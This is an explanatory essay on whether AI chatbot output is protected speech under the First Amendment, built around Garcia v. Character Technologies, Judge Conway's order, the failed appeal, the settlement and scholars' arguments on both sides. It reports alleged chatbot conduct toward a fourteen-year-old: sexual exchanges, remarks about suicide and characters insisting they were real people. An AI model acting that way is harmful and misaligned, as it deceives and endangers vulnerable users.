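# Are AI chatbot outputs protected speech? The First Amendment defense in Garcia v. Character Technologies

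## The Garcia case and what the judge decided

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a wrongful-death lawsuit in the federal court in Orlando, Florida. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters play fictional people, celebrities and professionals. Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that the chatbots' words were speech, so all her claims were barred by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech.

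### How the First Amendment enters a private lawsuit

Character Technologies can plead free speech against Garcia's suit much as a publisher can against a censorship law. The First Amendment restrains government, and both parties are private, but the Supreme Court has treated a court's award of damages for speech as government action since *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 libel case. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), it rejected a damages award to a dead marine's father against a church whose members had picketed near the funeral.

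Whether the First Amendment defense succeeds depends on coverage and protection, which news reports about Garcia often confused. Coverage is whether the First Amendment applies to something, so that a court must test a restriction on it. Competitors who fix prices over the telephone use words, but courts punish them without a free-speech test because the First Amendment does not cover their agreement. Protection is whether what is covered survives that test. Incitement, meaning speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, does not survive it, and neither does obscenity.

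For other speech, the result depends on how strict the test is. A content-based restriction, which applies because of what someone says, normally triggers strict scrutiny. The state must then show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few rules pass. A content-neutral rule, such as a cap on the volume of concerts in a park, faces intermediate scrutiny. The state needs a substantial interest and must not burden much more speech than necessary to serve it. A rule that does not affect speech need only be reasonable. If the First Amendment does not cover chatbot output at all, legislatures can regulate it, and juries can award damages for harm it causes, about as freely as they can with a faulty appliance.

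### The suit and the defense

Garcia filed in October 2024 and amended her complaint that November. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out the facts as she alleged them. Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023. Within a couple of months he was dependent on it, especially on characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*, with whom he had romantic and sexual exchanges. He withdrew from his family and quit basketball, and a therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. Until the summer of 2024, the app stores rated Character.AI suitable for ages twelve and up.

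Garcia relied mainly on product liability law. She claimed that the defendants had designed the app defectively and failed to warn of its dangers, and she brought both claims under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and under negligence. She also sued for wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She sought money and a court order requiring changes to the app.

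Google was involved in the case because of its history with the founders of Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. As Google engineers, they had built LaMDA, a large language model (LLM), which generates text using patterns learned from huge amounts of writing. In 2021 they asked to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to found Character Technologies. Garcia alleged that the model behind their app began at Google, and that from May 2023 Google supplied specialized computing that the product could not have existed without. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's model in a deal worth $2.7 billion and rehired both men. Google denied any part in the app, and its spokesperson told Futurism that the two companies were "entirely separate".

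On January 24, 2025, Character Technologies filed a motion to dismiss, which asks a court to end a case before anyone gathers evidence. The court decides the motion as if the complaint's facts were true. In *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, the legal scholar Clay Calvert (2025) identified three main arguments. First, the company argued that courts had repeatedly relied on the First Amendment to dismiss, at this same early stage, suits blaming media companies for a young person's suicide or violence. Second, it argued that a victory for Garcia would change what the app's users could hear, violating their First Amendment right to receive information and ideas. Third, it argued that product liability law did not cover services or intangible ideas. The company cited failed suits over an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons, and its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference"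 (quoted in Courthouse News).

Calvert noted that basing the defense on the audience's right to receive speech had a tactical advantage, because a court could rule for the company without deciding whether the chatbot or its makers were speaking. In its reply brief, the company made the broadest version of this argument, claiming that listeners may receive speech "regardless of its source" (quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*).

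Garcia replied that the app's output expresses no human will because the model only predicts responses and does not understand them, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. She added that listeners' rights derive from a human speaker's rights.

### The order, step by step

Judge Anne C. Conway heard argument on April 28, 2025, and the court entered her 49-page order (785 F. Supp. 3d 1157) on May 21. Under the usual standard, she accepted Garcia's factual allegations as true, drew reasonable inferences in Garcia's favor, and asked whether the claims were plausible.

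Conway first considered whether Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. A party can normally assert only its own. Third-party standing, which lets a party assert someone else's rights, usually requires a close relationship with that person and some obstacle that keeps them from defending the rights themselves. Courts relax these requirements for sellers, and relax them further when free speech is at stake. Conway compared the company with a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men, and with a lecturer, convicted of supplying contraceptives, whom it had allowed to invoke the rights of unmarried people. She concluded that the company could assert its users' rights, but she called their right to receive the output "purported" and put "speech" in quotation marks. In a footnote, she added that the chatbot itself is not a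 person and has no constitutional rights.

The defendants still had to convince Conway that there was speech for users to receive. They relied on a sentence from the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court above hers, that "speech is speech", and on comparisons with video-game characters and social media, both of which the Supreme Court has protected under the First Amendment. Conway found that they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She wanted to know how chatbots resemble these media, because the Supreme Court had given reasons for protecting them. Video games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and a platform expresses something when it selects other people's posts for a collection of its own. The defendants had not shown that either reason applied to chatbots.

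She then considered Garcia's argument that nothing counts as speech unless someone intends to express something. The defendants answered that this requirement belongs to the test for expressive conduct, such as flag burning, and doesn't apply to words. Conway agreed that the requirement comes from that test. But she reasoned that because the test is meant to determine whether conduct is enough like speech to deserve the same treatment, speech itself must be expressive. Her reasoning on this point is brief given how much depends on it. One of the opinions she cited for it, a concurrence from another circuit, is hard to square with her conclusion, since its author wrote that courts had never required pure speech to convey a particularized message.

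Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had questioned in a 2024 case whether a platform that leaves moderation to an AI tool has made an expressive choice, meaning a human decision to convey a message. The chatbot's output seemed to her more like that situation "at this stage of the litigation". She also cited a recent decision by another judge in her district, who had declined to dismiss a case "in its infancy" because the question had no binding authority and other courts were split on it.

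The remaining argument was that the app was not a product. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, but they disagree about whether apps and social media platforms are products. Conway followed a Florida trial court that had treated the Lyft app as a product because the plaintiff blamed a crash on the app's design rather than on anything it communicated. Garcia objected to content, namely sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also made design claims, which blamed the harm on how the company built or sold the product. She said the app did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or shut out indecent material, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. Conway let the product claims go forward "so far as" they arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

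Most of the remaining fight concerned Florida law, and Garcia won nearly all of it.

| Claim | Result | Conway's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Goes forward | By releasing the app the defendants created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Failure to warn | Goes forward | Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers |
| Breach of a Florida law against simulating sexual acts online for minors | Goes forward | Neither side offered more than bare assertion on whether text messages qualify |
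| Deceptive trade practices | Goes forward | Garcia described characters that insisted they were real people |
| Unjust enrichment | Goes forward | The judge could not yet say that access to the app was fair payment for Sewell's data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed, with no chance to amend | There was no physical contact, and the conduct was aimed at Sewell and not at his mother |

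Google remained a defendant on the theories that it had supplied a component of a defective product and that it had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute one. Garcia had offered to drop Google's parent company, Alphabet. The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and they could raise that objection again after Garcia's lawyers had gathered evidence on it.

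### What "not prepared" means

Judge Conway declined to hold that the chatbot's output is speech, but she did not rule that it isn't. Accepting the First Amendment defense would have ended the case immediately, and she ruled that the defendants had not yet shown they were entitled to that. They could raise the defense again at summary judgment, when a judge looks at the evidence and decides whether anything is left for a jury, or at trial.

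Evidence might well have affected Conway's First Amendment ruling and other parts of her order. She said it was unclear how much a user's own description of a character shapes what the character says, and nobody had yet testified about the choices the company's staff made when training and tuning the model. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued in a brief supporting Garcia that a court could not settle the First Amendment question without such facts. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), pointed out that Conway could not consider anything Google or the startup had done to fix the early safety concerns, and that proof of such fixes could overturn her inference that Google knew the app was defective.

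The order also does not bind courts in other cases, because it is a federal trial judge's ruling. Other judges, even in the same courthouse, may follow its reasoning if it persuades them or reach the opposite conclusion.

Conway did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected, but many accounts went further than she did. TechSpot, in *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected by First Amendment*, reported that she had ruled that free speech protections cannot apply to a chatbot. NetChoice, a trade group that supported the company, described a "ruling that generative AI outputs are not protected". Conway also found only that the company could argue that users have a right to receive the chatbots' words. A news report carried by the Free Speech Center said she had found that they do have this right, though it correctly quoted "not prepared" and "at this stage". Character.AI's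 statement, which Futurism printed, was closer to the text, saying that the court "was not ready to rule" on all of its arguments.

The defendants still lost the chance to use a First Amendment defense when it is most valuable, at the start of a case, before a company has to hand over documents and send its executives to be questioned. By August 2025 Shazeer had produced about 430 documents, and both founders sat for depositions, according to filings attached to the *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), which Garcia gave to a US Senate subcommittee that September. She told the senators that the court had "so far" rejected the free-speech argument and asked Congress to make clear that the First Amendment is no defense for exploiting children through AI products.

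### The appeal that failed, and the end of the case

Character Technologies tried to appeal immediately. As FIRE, a free-speech group, explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a defendant has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The trial judge can permit an appeal if the order involves a controlling and debatable question of law whose answer might significantly speed up the end of the case. FIRE, which called Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory", urged her in a brief to permit the appeal. It argued that the question mattered far beyond this lawsuit and that higher courts should not have to wait, perhaps for years, to rule on it. The family conceded that the question might be important or controversial but denied that an answer would move the litigation along, Mealey's reported in *Family* (2025). Four groups of outside supporters offered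 briefs for the company, but Conway refused them all as unhelpful, Mealey's reported in *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

The judge then denied permission for an immediate appeal, as MLex reported on July 15 in *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). She wrote that the case would continue even if the Eleventh Circuit reversed her, and that the appeal judges would have to examine the family's factual allegations to review her ruling. *Open Letter to Jason Kuo* (2026), on a BASIS Independent student blog, gives a fuller account of her reasoning. Because Garcia was challenging design features as well as words, the parties would still have had to dispute which level of scrutiny applied and whether any exception to protection did. A ruling that the First Amendment covers chatbot output would not have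 settled whether it protects the output in this case.

The dispute over the founders continued in December 2025, when Garcia argued that Shazeer had controlled the company so completely that it was his alter ego. According to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, court filings showed on January 7, 2026 that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle her suit and others over harm to underage users, including the suicide of a second teenager. In late February the settlement was still pending while law firms argued over fees. The agreement came before any ruling on a full record, so neither Conway nor the Eleventh Circuit decided whether the output was speech.

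## The case that chatbot outputs are protected

No court decided in *Garcia* whether the First Amendment covers chatbot outputs, so the fullest arguments that it does are in briefs and articles by outsiders. They rely on three rights: the user's right to receive what a chatbot writes, the maker's right of editorial control over it, and the user's right to speak with its help. None of these requires the chatbot to have rights. FIRE (2025) said in its brief that it knew of no party, in *Garcia* or any other case, who had claimed First Amendment rights for an AI system. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024) that although AI is not human, restrictions on it may raise serious First Amendment issues when they affect human speakers or listeners.

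### The user's right to receive

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson consider listeners' right to receive speech the strongest argument for protection, and Character Technologies built its defense on it. The main precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1965. A 1962 statute required the Post Office to hold back unsealed foreign mail that the Treasury considered "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the addressee a card and destroyed the item unless he returned the card within 20 days. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, sued after the Post Office held back his copy of the *Peking Review*.

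Lamont won. Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the Court, ruled on the "narrow ground" that requiring a person to ask the government in writing for his mail burdens his own First Amendment rights. Douglas thought the card would deter people with sensitive jobs, such as schoolteachers without tenure. This was the first time the Court struck down an act of Congress on First Amendment grounds, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda*.

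*Lamont* matters for chatbots because the senders' rights were doubtful. In a concurring opinion, Justice William Brennan wrote that the case might have been "troublesome" if the readers had relied on the senders' rights, since it was unclear whether the First Amendment protects propaganda that a foreign government prints abroad. He did not have to decide that question because the readers claimed a right of their own. Without such a right, he wrote, there would be a "barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers".

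Two later cases support the same right. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, yet the Court held that it does protect a right "to receive information and ideas". Corbin Barthold, Internet Policy Counsel at the technology think tank TechFreedom, relies on *Stanley* in his paper *AI + 1A* (2026) but admits that the opinion is partly about privacy in the home. In *Virginia Pharmacy* (1976), the Court struck down a state ban on advertising prescription drug prices. The pharmacist's motive was commercial, but the Court gave great weight to the customer's interest in knowing the price.

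Volokh and colleagues extend this reasoning to AI. They note that courts generally hold that constitutional rights end at death, but that readers still have a protected interest in the works of Aristotle and Machiavelli. They argue that people can learn at least as much from an AI program as from advertisers or foreign propagandists. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives the examples of a patient who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis and a tenant who asks about her legal rights. If a state blocks the answers, the patient and the tenant lose information they wanted.

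However, all these precedents involved human authors who meant to tell people something, including the editors of the *Peking Review*, the pharmacists of Virginia and Aristotle. *Lamont* established that readers can win without proving that the sender has rights, but it did not establish that they can win when there is no sender. Opponents can also cite *Virginia Pharmacy*, where the Court wrote that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker". Garcia ties the listener's right to a human speaker, and the law professors Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik have likewise argued that it extends only to communications that humans generate.

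Volokh and colleagues answer that the right rests on the value of the words to the person who hears them, and that words can have this value no matter who or what composed them. Barthold concedes that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as completing the speaker's right to speak. But he cites passages where the justices valued information for its own sake, including a 1986 opinion on the public's interest in a wide range of ideas, "wholly apart from the speaker's interest in self-expression".

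In *The Listener's First Amendment*, Christian Dobson Santiago (2026) proposes that judges ask whether the output carried meaning for the user rather than whether the machine spoke. He cites a 1983 case in which the Eleventh Circuit refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat because a cat is not a person. He points out that this did not settle the rights of anyone who wanted to hear the cat.

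Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, objects that courts have upheld a ban on election spending by certain foreigners, even though American voters might have wanted to hear them. Volokh and colleagues reply that this ruling depends on special rules about foreigners' part in elections and leaves *Lamont* intact.

Barthold also cites *Smith v. California* (1959) to argue that a rule for AI companies can limit what users read, although users stay free to read whatever the companies still produce. In *Smith*, the Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. A bookseller who feared liability would stock fewer books, and the public would have less to read.

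So extending these cases from human authors to a machine depends more on the Court's reasons than on its holdings. Those reasons apply fully to some chatbot output. Volokh and colleagues imagine a state law against AI output that criticizes the government or discusses abortion. Such a law would keep people from hearing arguments that might persuade them, and it is hard to see why their loss would be smaller because a model wrote the sentences.

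### The maker's editorial control

The argument from editorial control relies on the majority opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, a 2024 U.S. Supreme Court case. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove, rank and label their users' posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws might apply to. But the majority also explained why the appeals court in the Texas case was wrong to hold that content moderation is "not speech".

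The majority relied on earlier rulings that Florida could not make a newspaper print replies from political candidates it had criticized (1974), and that Massachusetts could not make the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade admit a gay and lesbian group (*Hurley*, 1995). The newspaper and the organizers were each choosing among other people's messages to make a product of their own, and the majority held that this choosing is itself expression. In its view, Facebook and YouTube do the same when they apply their written standards to posts in their main feeds, even though they let nearly everything in, as the parade organizers had. A state also may not interfere because it wants a better balance of views. By contrast, the Court had upheld a requirement that law schools let military recruiters hold interviews, because a school that does so is not expressing anything.

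The most detailed comparison between such choices and the making of a chatbot is in the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) by two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The groups took no position on who should win *Garcia*, but urged Judge Conway to allow an immediate appeal. They describe a series of human decisions, each closer than the last to the words on the user's screen.

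| Stage | What people at the company decide | Example from CDT and EFF |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which texts and images the model learns from, and how workers label them | Workers who sort pictures into sexual and nonsexual pass their own judgments on to the system |
| Model specification, a written set of rules for the model | What the model should and should not write | OpenAI tells its model not to give detailed steps for making weapons |
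| Reinforcement learning, in which people grade the model's draft answers | Which answers deserve a high grade | A company could tell graders to reward criticism of abortion |
| System prompt, the standing instructions for a conversation | The chatbot's manner, and topics to stress or avoid | Programmers at X had its chatbot bring up a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated answers |

CDT and EFF argue that a chatbot's outputs can be protected even if nobody at the company knows what it will write. They point to ELIZA, an early chatbot whose creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote its rules by hand. When a user mentioned their mother, ELIZA asked about other relatives. Weizenbaum could not foresee every reply either, because the replies often quoted the user. The groups add that cable companies have a protected interest in choosing channels, even though they don't control every program on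 them.

FIRE found support in Garcia's own complaint, in which she blamed her son's death on the defendants' "deliberate programming decisions" and alleged that they controlled all the characters. A plaintiff who wants to hold a company responsible for a chatbot's words has reason to stress the company's control over them, but doing so makes it harder to argue that no human choice lies behind them. Barthold makes a similar point about Google's image generator, which produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. He argues that people were angry at Google because they understood that it had made the choices behind those pictures, and Google soon changed those choices.

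*Moody* supports this argument only in part. The majority wrote that editorial choice counts as speech whether or not the material comes from third parties, which helps a company whose model composes new text. But it set aside feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online", and it suggested that carrying direct messages may involve less editorial choice than arranging a feed. A chatbot's answer depends on both the company's rules and what the user has just typed, so it falls between these cases. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* that the justices agreed only that a platform expresses itself when it enforces its own content guidelines. On that reading, a chatbot's refusal to discuss a forbidden subject is the closest match, and an ordinary reply on a subject that no rule mentions is a much weaker one.

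Supporters of coverage disagree about how strong this argument is. Volokh and colleagues have doubts, although Volokh co-wrote a 2012 white paper, commissioned by Google, that defended search results on similar grounds. They worry that the argument may protect too much, because hiring decisions also influence what a company says, and surely not all of them are speech. They also acknowledge that models produce text their makers neither wrote nor contemplated. They cite the law professor Dan Burk, who compares AI output to shapes in the clouds, which we can find meaningful although nobody meant anything by them. But they think this comparison goes too far, since companies build and refine models to write things that people understand. They call the question hard and say that users' rights may make answering it unnecessary.

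Barthold is much more confident. He argues that an expressive result is protected if a human made some choice anywhere along the chain that produced it. He points out that Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, yet nobody doubts that the First Amendment covers his paintings. He also reads *Hurley* to mean that the parade organizers would have had First Amendment protection even if they had excluded no one. That goes further than the *Moody* majority, which stressed that the organizers had "decided to exclude a message" they did not like.

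In *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, Clay Calvert thinks *Garcia* never depended on the chatbot makers' choices, because the rights at stake were the users'. He therefore finds it odd that Judge Conway turned to Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, which concerns editorial decisions.

### The user's own expression

People also use chatbots to produce things they want to say themselves. Volokh and colleagues compare a chatbot to a camera. Several federal appeals courts have held that people may record the police in public, because a recording is material for their own later speech. Neither the camera nor the person filming is speaking at the time, but a ban on filming would still restrict speech. They add that the "press" in the First Amendment was originally a machine.

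CDT and EFF regard a chatbot's output as mainly the user's expression when the user uses it for a sermon, wedding vows, or a polite email asking a neighbor to turn the music down. FIRE goes further and calls chatbot conversations collaborative, because the user's requests guide every answer. It also takes a federal court's decision to block a California law on deceptive AI deepfakes of election candidates as an implicit finding that AI output is speech. But that law restricted what people could distribute, so the ruling is more relevant to people who use AI to speak than to a chatbot's replies to a private user.

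This argument is strongest when the user adopts the words and passes them on, but it becomes strained when the user is the audience. CDT and EFF cite the journalist who was astonished in 2023 when Microsoft's chatbot described its secret desires. They argue that his prompts had in effect told the chatbot to pretend, so the output reflected his wish to create speech with that meaning, even though he didn't realize it. But it is difficult to treat a statement as someone's own expression when he did not know he was making it. Sewell Setzer's conversations raise the same problem, because his mother's suit concerned the chatbot's messages rather than the ones he wrote.

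### New media and the danger of government control

All three arguments draw on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that the principles of free speech "do not vary" when a new medium appears. California had argued that games are different because the player takes part in the violence. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that children had been able to shape a book's plot by choosing which page to turn to since at least 1969, when *The Adventures of You: Sugarcane Island* was published.

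Calvert thinks chatbots are speech for the same reasons video games are, since both communicate ideas through characters and dialogue, and algorithms have long controlled how game characters respond to players. FIRE likens the *Game of Thrones* chats to fan fiction, or to a conversation with an actor in costume. It also cites a federal judge in Illinois who applied the First Amendment to video games in April 2025. The judge relied on the games' algorithms having generated words and images that their "human creators intended", but whether a language model's creators intended its words is in dispute. *Brown* is a good answer to the objection that chatbots fall outside the First Amendment because they are new or interactive, but it does not answer the objection that no person wrote the sentences.

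Supporters also warn about what a government could do if the First Amendment did not cover chatbots at all. EFF says the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. FIRE asks whether officials could make every AI system leave out the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black military pilots of the Second World War, or stop AI from producing campaign materials for their challengers. CDT and EFF imagine a state that forbids chatbots from writing wedding vows for same-sex couples. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, an essay for Liberalism.org, advises readers to picture these powers in the hands of their political enemies.

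Officials have already tried to influence what chatbots say. In July 2025 President Trump ordered that language models used by the federal government be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favor "ideological dogmas" such as diversity programs. Barthold thinks the order may be constitutional because it concerns the government's own tools, but that the same order for all models would plainly not be. FIRE has described officials pressuring a company whose chatbot had ranked Trump in a way they said defied "objective facts". FIRE argues that if AI output had no First Amendment protection, officials could dictate the ranking.

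This is a strong argument against placing chatbot outputs entirely outside the First Amendment. It does not show that the makers have rights of their own, since the users' right to receive speech would be enough to defeat a ban on political criticism. It also leaves open whether everything a chatbot writes deserves the same treatment as its political answers. FIRE believes there is no principled way to separate the two, because in every case the model is arranging words into messages that people can understand.

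FIRE also argues that treating chatbot outputs as something other than speech would hurt some people who want to sue AI companies. Defamation requires a false statement of fact. If a chatbot's words are not speech, FIRE reasons, they cannot defame anyone, and people whom chatbots falsely accuse of crimes would lose their claims.

### The worry about business regulation

The main objection to protecting chatbot outputs is that companies will use free-speech rights to escape ordinary regulation. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it violated freedom of contract, and for the next three decades courts struck down many labor and business laws on the same ground. The law professor Genevieve Lakier argues that the modern First Amendment has its own "Lochner problem." Dobson Santiago illustrates it with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011),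 in which the Court treated the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions as speech and struck down a state privacy law.

In an abstract in *The Pluralist Model of Speech* (2017), Yale law professor Jack Balkin predicted that companies that rely on algorithms and AI would invoke the First Amendment against privacy guarantees and consumer protection. In *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment* (2023), he added that when the interests of digital companies and their users conflict, the companies are more likely to win. This is a particular problem for the right to receive speech, because a company can assert that right on its users' behalf. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies invoked its users' rights against the mother of one user.

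Events since then support the prediction. According to *From Gods to Google*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, technology firms "wasted no time" in attacking new laws with a 2023 ruling in favor of a web designer who did not want to make sites for same-sex weddings. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block a California law requiring AI developers to disclose information about their training data. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the Knight First Amendment Institute, an organization devoted to free speech, announced a brief defending that law against this use of free speech. In *Garcia*, the trade group NetChoice and its partner, Chamber of Progress, also raised business interests openly, warning in NetChoice's *Amicus Brief Asking U.S. District Court in Garcia v. CharacterAI* that doubt about protection could deter investment.

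Defenders reply that courts can already tell business regulation from censorship. TechFreedom president Szóka (2025), in *The First Amendment's red line between the expressive and commercial realms*, traces the distinction to 1945 and points out that publishers have never been immune from antitrust law. The *Moody* majority likewise named competition law as a legitimate way to keep many sources of information available. Eugene Volokh, replying to Lakier and her co-author Evelyn Douek in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech and Private Power* (2025), notes that *Moody* gave owners no categorical right to control their property. Barthold accepts that consumer, labor, privacy and environmental rules can all apply to AI firms. Daniel Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, adds that a law may punish output that the First Amendment does not protect.

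The reply works well for rules about mergers, wages or energy use, which have little to do with what a chatbot tells anyone. It works less well for rules about the conversation itself, on which the defenders disagree. Barthold thinks that a legal duty of care for a product that consists of speech is a "duty to censor". Dobson Santiago would allow regulation of a chatbot's design and apply the First Amendment only to the ideas it expresses. But he admits that the design and the ideas are often the same thing: if a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate, manipulative language, the defect is in what the chatbot says.

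## The case that chatbot outputs are not protected

The argument against protection is that speech requires a human being who chooses to express something. When a chatbot answers a user, nobody at the company has written, read or chosen the answer. The user has not chosen it either, since he does not know in advance what it will be. On this view, the answer is nobody's speech, and a jury that awards damages for it does not restrict anyone's freedom to speak.

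Supporters of protection have attacked every step.

| Step in the argument | Who rejects it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Speech requires a human choice to express something | Character Technologies | The First Amendment mentions speech, not speakers |
| Nobody at the company chose the answer | Barthold, CDT and EFF | People at the company chose the training data, the rules and the grades that shaped it |
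| The user did not choose it | Sunstein, FIRE | The user's prompt guides the model, which serves as the user's instrument |
| If it is nobody's speech, nobody can claim protection for it | Volokh and colleagues | Users have their own right to receive it |

### Justice Barrett's question

The closest support for this argument from the Supreme Court is a question in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's *Moody* concurrence. She joined the majority, which treated a platform's choices among posts as expression. But in a passage quoted in The Illusion of More's *Are AI Outputs Protected Speech?*, she imagined platform owners who "hand the reins" to an AI tool and ask it simply to remove "hateful" content. If a language model then decides what is hateful, she asked, has a human being with First Amendment rights made an expressive choice? She added that technology may "attenuate the connection" between removing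 a post and people's right to decide for themselves which ideas deserve expression.

Barrett contrasted this with a case in which people decide what to remove, such as posts promoting a particular candidate, and build an algorithm to find it. She thought the First Amendment protects that decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting on its own. On her reasoning, protection depends on how much people decide before the machine takes over, but she did not say how much is enough.

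Judge Conway thought the chatbot's output was more like the moderation that owners leave to AI. But Barrett's contrast could help either side. A company that only tells its model to be an engaging companion resembles those owners, while one that writes detailed rules on how its model should discuss suicide is more like the people who built an algorithm to carry out their own decision. Barrett's opinion was also about deleting other people's posts, and no other justice joined it.

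### Garcia's argument and the talking cat

Garcia argued that the output expresses no human will, partly because it is unpredictable. She told the court that people can neither fully examine nor control the system, Law360 reported. On intent, she relied mainly on *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), a flag-burning case in which the Supreme Court asked whether the protester had meant to convey a particularized message.

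The company denied that words need such intent. It quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers", according to the National Constitution Center. But Scalia was defending the rights of corporations, which are made up of people. In *Hurley*, the parade case, the Court said that protection does not require a narrow, easily stated message, because that requirement would exclude Jackson Pollock's paintings. This is a problem for Garcia's test, but her broader point about intent still holds because Pollock meant to paint.

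Garcia also relied on *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*, which involved Blackie the Talking Cat. Blackie's owners had trained him to make sounds resembling human speech and asked the public for contributions. When Augusta made them buy a business license, they sued, claiming that the city had violated their freedom of speech. They lost because the license rule was meant to raise revenue from occupations and was not aimed at speech. In a footnote, the judges also refused to hear Blackie's own claim. They added that Blackie could "clearly speak for himself", so his owners had no need to assert any free-speech rights he might have.

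Garcia called *Miles* a "large obstacle" for the defendants. The company correctly answered that a humorous three-sentence footnote does not address listeners. The judges' refusal to let the owners assert Blackie's rights does not help Garcia either, because Character Technologies was asserting the rights of its human users. The case also leaves open whether people can speak through a trained animal, since the owners lost their own claim for a different reason. *Miles* is a good answer to the claim that a chatbot has free-speech rights, but the company's defense did not depend on that claim.

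### Whether anyone speaks through the model

*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston and an adviser to the Center for AI Safety, wants safety laws to survive in court. He argues that a chatbot's output is not the speech of its makers, its users, the AI itself or the company that owns it.

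Salib thinks the makers of general chatbots aren't trying to convey a particular message through the outputs. The designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player is a border agent in a totalitarian state, does have a message about such states. The designer can let chance generate some scenes but must keep out any that make tyranny look humane, or the message is lost. Chatbot makers, by contrast, want a system that can write about almost anything. Salib had GPT-4 describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which probably nobody at OpenAI has any message to convey. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, told him that its favorite Beatle was Paul, and Anthropic would not regard that answer as a failure even if everyone at the company preferred George.

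Salib argues that the makers also lack the control over a model's outputs that would make those outputs their speech. Engineers do not write the rules by which a model picks its words. The model acquires them in training, and they are too complex for anyone to read. Engineers can adjust the model afterward by grading its answers, which Salib compares to raising a child. A mother may teach her son to be kind, and he may then say that he loves Aunt Jennifer. Nobody would take that as a statement by his mother, who may not even like Jennifer.

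The comparison is convincing for rootworms but much less so for subjects that a company's rules address. If a company orders its model to defend a certain political view, the model's answers carry a message that people at the company chose. Salib's argument also fits a general assistant better than it fits Character.AI, where people write the characters' descriptions and each character is supposed to stay in its role, much like a character in a game.

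An article in Lawfare compares AI companies with newspaper publishers. A publisher sets an editorial direction by hiring reporters and creating workplace procedures, and an AI company does so by selecting data and fine-tuning its model. But reporters have free-speech rights, so a news story is somebody's speech even if the publisher never saw it. A chatbot's output has no reporter behind it, so the company can rely only on its own editorial direction, and its claim should be stronger where that direction is more specific.

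Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, would let courts decide whether a human link remains from evidence such as how much of the training data came from people and whether prompts meaningfully shape the results. Mwafulirwa concludes that the link remains for current chatbots. But human training data is weak evidence of expressive choice, because the people who wrote it did not choose the chatbot's reply.

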